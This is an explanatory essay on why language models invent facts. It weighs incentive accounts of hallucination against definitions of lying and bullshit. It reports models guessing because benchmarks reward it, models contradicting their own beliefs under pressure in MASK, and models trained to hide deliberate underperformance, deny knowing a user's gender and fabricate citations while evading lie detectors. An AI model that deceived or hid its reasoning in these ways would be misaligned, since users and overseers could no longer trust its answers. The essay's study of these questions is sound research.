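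The number of birthdays that appeared once is used to estimate how many questions will be about birthdays that never appeared. The 20% of errors need not involve the birthdays that appeared once, since a model could memorise all of those.

Kalai and Vempala proved a similar result earlier, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but without prompts or abstention. That left open whether clean training text with many "I don't know" responses would solve the problem. The newer theorem allows for such text, and the bound still holds. According to Kalai and colleagues, experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and invention.

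The error account predicts few mistakes about widely repeated facts, such as Einstein's birthday, and many about dates that appear in a single obituary or nowhere. It does this without mentioning beliefs or intentions. It also fits the three different dates DeepSeek-V3 gave.

The singleton rate explains invented references less well. Authors publicise their work, so a typical book or article appears on web pages, in CVs and in other people's bibliographies, and few should appear only once in the training data. Yet invented references are among the best-known errors of language models. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

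They give the same kind of explanation for miscounted letters. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3. Models receive text as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. "Poor model" is a reasonable explanation in both cases, but it can explain almost any error after the fact, so it is a weaker prediction than the one about singletons.

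### Why the guesses survive post-training

These theorems apply to base models, and post-training can move a model away from its training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. They point out that a program would never invent anything if it used a stored list of questions and answers and a calculator, and returned "I don't know" for everything else.

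"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that assistants still invent facts because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess can therefore only help. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365. If two models know the same things, the one that always guesses will outscore the one that abstains when uncertain.

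Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, which grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, the instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with some hallucinations. Access to web search doesn't change the incentive, since a guess still has a better chance of earning credit than abstaining whenever the search fails. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters can add to the pressure to guess because they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

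The 2026 version of the paper reports an experiment with two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues first asked the questions without explaining the scoring, then told the models that abstaining would earn nothing and that they should make their best guess.

| Model | Scoring | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
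| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini's wrong answers nearly quadrupled, although the model itself had not changed. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, so o4-mini's lead under ordinary scoring came from guessing more often. The experiment does not show that rewards in training made o4-mini guess, because it varied only the instructions.

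### A rule that makes abstention pay

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, the expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q)L

This is above zero only if q > L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants answers only when q exceeds a threshold t can therefore set L = t/(1 − t).

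At a threshold of t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2, which the 2026 version corrects.) A model with 60% confidence in its answer has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading, the same answer has an expected score of 0.6 points. The table gives the model's expected score at four thresholds.

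| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score when 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some versions of the American SAT used. Stating the penalty matters because the right amount of caution depends on the situation. A made-up acronym usually does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. A model given the penalty can guess in a quiz and abstain where mistakes would do serious harm.

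Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of early 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with stated penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers. All four abstained more as the penalty rose but still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The researchers also tried a safeguard in which a model abstained if two of its own answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered every model's score under ordinary grading, which gives developers a reason not to use it.

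### How often models invent facts now

The best independent figures for late 2026 come from Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, and a score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The test also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have abstained. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' board was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

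If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale implies, Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and about 22% wrong, and abstains or gives a partial answer on the remaining 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% right and about 5% wrong. When Fable 5.1 doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two-thirds of the time, compared with about one time in nine for Carbon.

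Progress has been fast. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. By April 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on its board was 17% and the highest accuracy was 57%. These figures probably understate the improvement, because an update in October lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy.

Scoring practice has begun to change too. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis dropped three tests from its main index and added others, including AA-Omniscience. One of the dropped tests was MMLU-Pro, which was among the nine that gave no credit for abstaining. This is only part of what Kalai and colleagues want. They argue that adding another hallucination test will have little effect while most prominent tests still reward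 guessing.

### Objections

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, attribute hallucination to the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, rather than to incentives. On their view, a transformer only continues patterns of text. It must always produce a next token and has no internal means of withholding an answer. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is, not whether the model knows something. It can learn to output "I don't know" as another pattern, but it has no basis for deciding when the phrase is appropriate. They conclude that only an external check can eliminate hallucination, and report that their own, the Licensing Oracle, did so by comparing claims with a structured database and making the model abstain when a claim failed.

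Kalai and colleagues also think that pretraining produces invented facts, but for reasons more general than the transformer. The claim that a model can't tell when to abstain is harder to defend. When GPT-5-mini was free to abstain, about 43% of its answers were right. When it had to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions but gained only 6 percentage points of accuracy. Roughly one in ten of the extra guesses was right, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), which covers ten open models, goes further and attributes hallucination to an internal circuit that controls whether a model answers or abstains.

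GPT-5-mini's abstentions were still far from reliable, because more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. An external check may well be the best remedy where a good database exists. The Licensing Oracle's success shows that such a check is sufficient, but does not rule out other remedies.

In an essay on the OpenAI paper, Wei Xing accepts that incentives matter but doubts that better tests would change them. Xing argues that consumer companies will keep selling systems that guess, because users want confident answers and estimating uncertainty takes extra computation. The safeguard that compares two answers does need extra computation, since it requires two replies and a further step to compare them. But Gemini 4 Carbon now ranks first on AA-Omniscience while leaving more than a third of the questions without a full answer, so commercial pressure has at least not prevented companies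 from building cautious models, though it is less clear whether users like them.

The most serious gap is in the evidence about cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, inability to retrieve the fact and a reward for not abstaining, but don't separate them experimentally. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest reply differs. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) likewise lists "rewards favor answering" as a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would randomly assign different reward rules in training, then compare inventions, useful answers and needless abstentions on the same questions.

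Until someone does this, the incentive account includes a proof that guessing maximises scores on most tests, but no proof that this is why models guess. The contrast between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini is mixed evidence for the account. It shows that a developer can greatly reduce guessing, but OpenAI did so while most prominent tests still rewarded it.

### Is a rewarded guess an error?

The date "03-07" is wrong, but guessing it may have been the best strategy given how the model was trained. A base model can do no better than spread its probability over all the dates when a person is missing from the training text. If a test has no penalty for wrong answers, an assistant's best option is to name one of those dates. Similarly, a student who guesses B on a multiple-choice exam may get the answer wrong even though guessing was the right choice. "Error" fits the date, but it can wrongly suggest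 that the system malfunctioned. It also suggests that the remedy is more knowledge, which would not help with questions that nobody can answer from the available information.

The word "error" fits a lucky guess less well. If DeepSeek-V3 had happened to produce Kalai's real birthday, the reply would have contained no error, but it would have been just as baseless. The user would have had the right date but a mistaken idea of how well supported it was. Presenting a guess as knowledge is therefore a separate fault from being wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) summarises DeVilling as arguing that training rewards fluent assertion over good grounds, and so produces models that "perform knowledge without possessing it".

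We could stretch "error" to cover this fault. A bathroom scale that displays grams but is accurate only to the nearest kilogram conveys too much precision, but nobody would call that pretending. Similarly, an unqualified "03-07" conveys far more confidence than the model's probabilities support. This error about confidence requires no more of a mind than the error about the date.

The comparison with a scale works less well for GPT-5-mini. A scale shows the same reading regardless of what anyone says about the stakes, whereas GPT-5-mini withheld most of its bad guesses in one condition and produced them in the other. Something in the model distinguished weak answers from stronger ones, and the instructions affected whether the weak ones reached the user. This falls well short of showing that the model believed its guesses were false. We lack even this evidence for DeepSeek-V3, because it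 never abstained.

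## Lying: whether the model says what it believes to be false

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (James Mahon, 2008) divides the traditional definition of lying into four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

On the traditional definition, a true statement can be a lie if the speaker believes it is false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, but by coincidence Gris is in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. By this definition Ibbieta lied, whereas a sincere mistake, however bad, is never a lie. So whether DeepSeek-V3 lied about Kalai's birthday depends on what it believed, not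 on the fact that the birthday is in autumn.

The traditional definition of lying requires a statement, not an assertion, so models might still be able to lie even if they can't assert things. But on a common account that Mahon cites, a speaker who states something must believe that her words have a standard use and intend the hearer to recognise that she is using them that way. A model with no beliefs or intentions couldn't state anything in this sense, so the evidence below matters mainly to people who think that models might have them.

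### Whether a liar must intend to deceive

Suppose a witness who fears a violent defendant swears that she saw nothing. She neither expects nor intends anyone in court to believe her. Many people would still say that she lied. Thomas Carson, Jennifer Saul and Roy Sorensen all hold that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. Carson and Saul instead require the speaker to guarantee in some way the truth of what she says, and Sorensen requires her to assert it. *Lying and Deception* notes that even if they are right, the traditional definition, which does require that intention, might still capture the kind of lie that philosophers mainly care about.

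Dropping the intention requirement makes it easier to count a model as a liar, because evidence about a model's intentions is even scarcer than evidence about its beliefs. Carson's view of what a liar must believe matters more for the birthday case. He holds that a speaker can be lying if she doesn't believe her statement is true, or thinks it is probably false, even if she doesn't believe it is false. Seana Shiffrin likewise counts people as liars if they flatly assert something they are agnostic about.

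People can also deceive without lying. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, but she went on a date with him the night before. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open-source models and found that some could reliably deceive with misleading statements that were not false. A detector that flags only statements the model represents as false could miss such cases.

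### The definition in symbols

Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, turn part of the definition into rules that a computer can apply. Let p be the speaker, q the addressee and σ the content of the statement. Bₚ is the list of things p believes and E is the list of facts. In slightly simplified notation, with the arrow meaning "holds if" and ⊨ meaning that a list supports a claim, the rules are:

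honest(p, σ) ← utter(p, q, inform(σ)) and Bₚ ⊨ σ

dishonest(p, σ) ← utter(p, q, inform(σ)) and Bₚ ⊭ σ

objective lie(p, σ) ← dishonest(p, σ) and E ⊭ σ

erroneous lie(p, σ) ← dishonest(p, σ) and E ⊨ σ

Ibbieta's claim about the cemetery is an erroneous lie, because he doesn't believe it, but it is true. If he had sent the guards to Madrid, his claim would have been an objective lie.

The rules give an odd result for the birthday if DeepSeek-V3's list of beliefs contains no birthday for Kalai. The system treats anything missing from the list as something the speaker believes to be false, so any date the model gives counts as dishonest. Its actual answer, 3 July, is wrong and therefore an objective lie, as any other wrong date would be, while the correct date would be an erroneous lie.

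Icard and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent a speaker who believes neither a claim nor its negation. They also leave out the intention to deceive, and use the mismatch between belief and statement as a stand-in. To represent the missing speaker, the notation would have to distinguish two conditions. With B for "the speaker believes", they are:

B¬σ (she believes that σ is false)

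¬Bσ (she does not believe that σ is true)

The traditional definition of lying requires the speaker to believe that what they say is false. Carson and Shiffrin accept a weaker condition, that the speaker doesn't believe what they say. A model that invents a fact out of ignorance doesn't believe its claim, but it probably doesn't believe the claim is false either.

### What could count as a belief

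The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973, in a passage that Williams and Bayne quote, that a machine could make assertions only in an impoverished sense. In his view, full assertion involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. Lying also depends on being able to say something different from what one believes, so a model needs something like a belief before it can lie.

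Some researchers deny that language models have beliefs. Emily Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", and Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this describes a model's task but not how it performs the task. Much of the text a model has to predict is about the world, and keeping track of what is true could be a good way to predict it. They conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the argument that a system trained to predict the next word cannot represent the world.

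One candidate for a model's beliefs is its output probabilities. DeepSeek-V3 probably gave 03-07 a fairly low probability, so on this view it regarded the date as probably false. Carson's wider definition would then count the reply as a lie, as long as the model also vouched for the date. But a model with no information about Kalai would give every date a low probability, including the right one. Giving a date a low probability doesn't amount to believing outright that it is wrong, just as someone can think a lottery ticket is unlikely to win without believing outright that it will lose. The probability that a model will write a date also differs from its estimate that the date is correct, even if calibration can bring the two numbers close together.

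### Reading truth from a model's activations

Other researchers look for beliefs inside the model, in its activations, the numbers that it computes while processing text. They train a probe, a small separate program that tries to tell from these numbers whether a statement is true. The method that Levinstein and Herrmann tested, which comes from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, works as follows:

1. Researchers collect statements with known truth values, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false).
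2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer for the end of the sentence, where information from all the earlier words is available.
3. They train the probe to turn these activations into a number close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The probe has no access to the words themselves.
4. They test it on a subject that was not in its training set, for example on animals after training on cities and companies.

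Levinstein and Herrmann's probes of LLaMA 30b classified between about 70% and 97% of the statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer. When they tested negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy on scientific facts fell from over 80% to around 40%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training set raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in simple sentences rather than truth itself.

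Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels. Their probe gives one score, p⁺, to a statement and another, p⁻, to its negation, and training minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises scores that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises scores close to 0.5. Burns and colleagues often got accuracy above 80%. But a probe that scores "The earth is flat" at 0.97 and "The earth is not flat" at 0.03 has a penalty of only 0.0009, because nothing in the formula depends on which sentence is true. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA, accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and the probes had mostly learned to recognise the word "not".

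Levinstein and Herrmann also doubt that better training data would solve the problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of these are also widely believed and easy to look up. A probe could therefore detect "true and commonly believed" and still pass every test. Requiring consistent probabilities doesn't rule this out. For any property P of a sentence x,

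Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x or not P) = 1

so "true and commonly believed" is just as coherent as "true".

Even an accurate probe might not be reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about stock prices. She can make excellent predictions by reversing his advice, but those predictions are not what he believes. Following Jacqueline Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann say a pattern of activations represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it in its task, and it can be wrong. The reversed forecasts carry information, but the uncle doesn't use them when he buys stocks.

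### Newer probes

Most probes have no category for statements that are neither true nor false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) added one. They tested 16 models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on true statements, false statements and statements about things the researchers had made up, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the made-up ones as true or false. Probes trained on all three classes did much better, which suggests that the models carry a signal for "neither" that is distinct from their signals for true and false. Pushing activations toward "true" affected correct words differently from random ones. This is some evidence that the models use the pattern, as Harding's conditions require.

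When a model guesses a birthday, one would hope to find a signal for "neither". But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's formal definition doesn't quite fit this case. They call a statement "neither" when the model gives too little support both to the statement and to its negation. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the year gives "not 3 July" a probability of 364/365, so by most thresholds it would class "3 July" as false, and the right date too. The signal itself may be a better guide than the definition, although it could also reflect how strange an invented name like "Staakess" is. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented names need checking against facts that models really don't know.

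In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test of lie detection. They compared four detectors on 31 models prompted to lie about trivia, and all four tended to work better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as deliberately doing badly at maths, and to deny it when asked. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

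| Detector | Models prompted to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, a separate model that read the written-out reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also found an error in a well-known earlier result that a probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false alarm rate of 1%. After correction, it caught 73%. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, so no existing probe could establish what DeepSeek-V3 believed about Kalai.

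### Comparing what a model says under pressure

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it has no reason to lie, which they can test without looking inside the model. They wrote about 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

For each example, the researchers give the model a prompt that creates pressure to say something false, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal. Separately, they ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Another model then works out which position each reply takes. If S is the position under pressure, B the consistent neutral answer and T the truth, then

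S ≠ B is a lie, and B ≠ T is an inaccuracy.

A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 4%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. If the model answers neutral questions inconsistently, the researchers record "no belief" and don't count what it said under pressure as a lie.

| Model | Share of examples with a lie |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
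| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |

These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them, so the table is weak evidence of how often current models lie. It does show that DeepSeek-V3, the model in the birthday case, often contradicted its own neutral answers when it had a reason to.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Part of the fall in honesty may come from the scoring, which can count a model as lying only when it has a settled view to contradict. Larger models had more such views, because they more often gave consistent answers to neutral questions. Still, the result is good evidence that making a model more knowledgeable doesn't by itself make it honest.

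A more serious doubt concerns intention. Ren and colleagues include an intention to deceive in their definition of lying but don't test for one. They designed the situations so that a false statement would plausibly mislead someone. In some of them, the model drafts text that a user could pass on to others. A human ghostwriter who drafted false statements for a client would be helping the client lie, but it is less clear that she would be lying herself.

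To check the scores, the researchers removed the original pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its replies had been honest. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time. This gives the verdicts some support, but GPT-4o could have reached the same answers by rereading the conversation and noticing a false statement, without any record of what it believed when it wrote the reply.

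*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes "fabricated statistics" prompts, a type of pressure especially close to invented facts, as testing whether a model will invent or manipulate numerical data. Under MASK's standard, a made-up figure is a lie only if the model consistently gives a different one when asked neutrally.

### Wrong answers despite available knowledge

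Models also contradict their own correct answers when nobody is pressing them to. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking each trivia question six times. They attributed a model's failure to ignorance if it never gave the right answer, and treated it as knowing the answer if it was right every time. They then asked the questions it always got right again in a different setting.

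In the mildest setting, the prompt contained one example and an instruction to give entirely factual and precise answers. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but now answered "Arctic fox". In this setting the models got 4% to 12% of the questions wrong despite having shown that they knew the answers. When the prompt included several wrong answers to other questions, the figure was 11% to 24%.

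The distinction seems real, because the two kinds of error respond differently to the same treatment. Adding an instruction to be factual, regardless of any problems in the text, corrected 9% to 51% of the errors made despite knowledge, but no more than about 3% of those made from ignorance. In a follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), adjusting the models' activations also helped much more when the model had the knowledge. *HACK* calls the errors made despite knowledge "dishonest", because the answers don't match the model's internal knowledge.

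"Dishonest" is too strong a word for the model's false answer, "Arctic fox". A driver who says "turn left" while pointing right has misspoken, not lied. She knows which way is which and would get it right if asked again, but her knowledge played no part in producing the wrong word. A liar uses her knowledge of the truth to avoid telling it. The model's correct answer to another phrasing of the question shows only that the knowledge was available somewhere in the model, not that the model used it to choose a false answer.

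Knowing how certain the model was does not help either. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes give wrong answers with high certainty even though they have the correct knowledge. A confident liar and a sincerely confused person could both produce such an answer.

Researchers define lying by models differently. Cooney and colleagues note that some earlier studies count a false statement as a lie if the model holds the contrary belief in any context. They require the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies, because a model trained to say the sky is green might have learned only a reflex. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a practical test that counts a reply as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it gets wrong something it otherwise gets right. The instruction gives the model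 a reason to depart from the truth, which was missing when Llama answered "Arctic fox". Meeting this test doesn't prove that the model lied, since it could follow the instruction by sincerely playing a character who holds the false belief.

### Which falsehoods are lies

The clearest cases of lying come from models whose reasoning contains the truth at the moment they deny it. Cooney and colleagues trained one model to treat its user as a woman. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about herself, the model used feminine forms. When she asked whether it believed she was male or female, it replied that it had no information about her gender. In its reasoning, it had written that it did know, and then "I should deny knowing the user's gender in my text output". Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what a model is computing, but here it is consistent with the feminine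 forms in the translation. If models can have beliefs and intentions, this reply meets all four of Mahon's conditions.

An invented fact can also be part of a lie. Another of their models fabricated plausible academic citations in answers about AI safety, reasoned explicitly about doing so, and denied it when asked. Many of the contradictions in MASK are probably lies too, although the evidence for each is weaker because the benchmark assumes the intention.

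By contrast, the birthday answer, "03-07", was not a lie on the traditional definition. DeepSeek-V3's three replies to the same neutral question differed, so MASK would record "no belief". Nobody had told the model to deceive, and the request gave it an easy way to avoid answering. Nothing suggests that it knew the real date and withheld it.

The reply may still have misled the user about whether the model knew the date. She had asked for the date only if the model knew it, so giving any date implied that it did. If DeepSeek-V3 had an internal signal that it was guessing, as GPT-5-mini seems to, the reply conveyed something false about the model's knowledge. That would be closer to Mary's remark about Valentino than to a lie, because the model implied that it knew the date without saying so.

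Carson's and Shiffrin's definitions make it easier to call the date itself a lie, because they don't require the speaker to believe that it is wrong. Whether it counts as a lie then depends mostly on whether DeepSeek-V3 asserted the date or vouched for it. But Shiffrin's definition would also count a correct date as a lie if it were a lucky guess.

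## Indifference to truth: whether the model is bullshitting

Someone who flatly states a date she has no view about hasn't lied on the traditional definition, but she hasn't made an honest mistake either. Harry Frankfurt called this kind of talk bullshit in his essay *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter has no interest in it. Frankfurt adds, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that the bullshitter hides this lack of interest.

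Fisher (2024) lists Frankfurt's conditions, following the philosopher Andreas Stokke:

1. The bullshitter doesn't care whether what she says is true.
2. She doesn't care what her audience believes about it.
3. She intends to hide the fact that she is bullshitting.
4. Bullshitting excludes lying.

Fisher's example is a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful. He has no idea whether they do, and doesn't care whether the residents agree as long as they think he is sincere.

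Bullshit can be true. indi.ca's *How ChatGPT Is A Bullshit Artist* quotes Frankfurt's comparison of bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is still a fake because of how it was made. So a lucky correct guess at Kalai's birthday could be bullshit just as much as the wrong answer "03-07".

Philosophers have attacked all four conditions, and many drop the third. Frankfurt called it the only indispensable mark of a bullshitter, but *Epistemically exploitative bullshit* lists Stokke and Don Fallis among those who disregard it. One of Frankfurt's own examples doesn't seem to meet it. When Fania Pascal was ill and told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over, she wasn't really trying to deceive him about how much she knew about dogs.

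G. A. Cohen proposed an alternative in 2002 that starts from the text. He defined bullshit as writing so unclear that nobody can make it clear, and he had certain French Marxists in mind. Its author may be sincere. Frankfurt accepted this as a second kind of bullshit. "03-07" doesn't fit Cohen's definition, because it clearly gives a day and a month, and most invented facts are similarly clear. But his method of judging the text first has proved more useful here than his definition.

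### The argument that ChatGPT bullshits

In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth, and use Frankfurt's third condition to divide it in two. A hard bullshitter means to mislead people about what she is up to, and a soft bullshitter doesn't. Their argument that ChatGPT is at least a soft bullshitter runs roughly as follows:

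1. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
2. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they reflect its design, and its developers designed it to produce convincing, humanlike text rather than accurate text.
4. So either way, it doesn't intend to convey truths.
5. Anything that produces statements without intending to convey truths is indifferent to whether they are true.
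6. So ChatGPT is a soft bullshitter.

They accept that ChatGPT is right more often than chance, because true sentences are often likely. Human bullshitters also say many true things, since some truth makes bullshit more convincing.

Step 5 is too strong as it stands, because a liar doesn't intend to convey truths either, yet she is far from indifferent to them. This objection doesn't apply to a system with no attitudes at all, since such a system wouldn't be trying to hide the truth. But lacking attitudes isn't enough for bullshitting, since rocks have no attitudes and don't bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like speech, and that its design makes it good at convincing people.

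A pocket calculator is a harder case than a rock. It has no intentions, and its display looks like a claim about a sum, so by steps 2 and 5 it bullshits every time it shows the right answer. If that is absurd, it is presumably because engineers built the calculator to get sums right. But then whether a device bullshits depends on what its designers built it to do, and the argument depends almost entirely on step 3, the claim about what developers designed chatbots to do.

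Hicks, Humphries and Slater also base their case for hard bullshit on ChatGPT's design. They say that its main function is to imitate human speech, and that a function acquired through training resembles an intention, much as biological functions do. ChatGPT would then be trying to pass for something with beliefs and an agenda of its own. They admit that this argument depends on controversial views about minds. The argument also fits poorly with chatbots that readily tell users they are AI.

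On practical grounds, they object, as Pearson does, that "hallucination" presents falsehoods as lapses in a normally reliable system. They also think the word encourages hype, leads engineers to try repairs that may not work, and lets companies blame the model. Hicks told Times Higher Education that he hoped the new terminology might put students off using the technology.

### Whether indifference requires a mind

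Someone can be indifferent to opera because she has heard a lot of it and doesn't care about it, or because she has never heard of it and so has no attitude towards it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater need only the second sense. Fisher notes that a critic could insist on the first, but grants them the point and raises a different difficulty. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what she *says* is true, and something without intentions may not say anything, just as wind in the trees can sound like "shh" without telling anyone to be quiet.

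Fisher therefore offers a definition that doesn't mention minds. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it responds to a request for facts with a proposition that it hasn't assessed for truth. This excludes rocks, as well as stories that a user has asked for.

Under this definition, a model can stop bullshitting. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such incident. ChatGPT placed it at a garden party in the summer of 1992 and added that Major came out smiling. A month later, ChatGPT answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of the incident. Other users could still get false accounts, so this is weak evidence of a lasting change, but it illustrates the kind of change Fisher means. A system could check a draft against online sources before showing it, or pass a calculation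 to other software. The sources needn't be good, since people who sincerely repeat a bad newspaper's errors aren't bullshitting.

Fisher's view fits the birthday case well if DeepSeek-V3 did nothing to check the date. It is less clear how the view applies to models that sort their own answers. In the experiment, GPT-5-mini withheld most of its weak answers when it was free to abstain but gave them when told to guess. If the sorting counts as an assessment, the guesses weren't bullshit by Fisher's definition, even though the assessment no longer kept them from the user. But Fisher also asks whether available information constrains the model's output, and by that standard the guesses probably were bullshit. The second standard seems better, because a check hardly protects the user if it doesn't affect the answer.

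Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, stays closer to Frankfurt's account. Tigard argues that a model's output may resemble bullshit, but the model isn't a bullshitter because it lacks the aims Frankfurt's bullshitter has. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* similarly accepts that models have a problem with the truth but denies that it is quite the same problem humans have. Tigard's argument is a good objection to the claim that models produce hard bullshit, which requires an aim. Against the claim that they produce soft bullshit, it mostly restates the disagreement about the definition, since Hicks, Humphries and Slater deliberately left the aim out of their definition of soft bullshit.

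### Judging the answer instead of the speaker

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan agree that models produce bullshit but object to calling all of a model's output bullshit. They would rather look at the output, as Cohen did. Wyatt sets out their reasons in *Output first*. First, models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so total indifference can't explain the bullshit they still produce. Second, a human bullshitter could have cared about the truth, but it is very contentious whether a model could. Third, a useful label should apply to some answers and not others.

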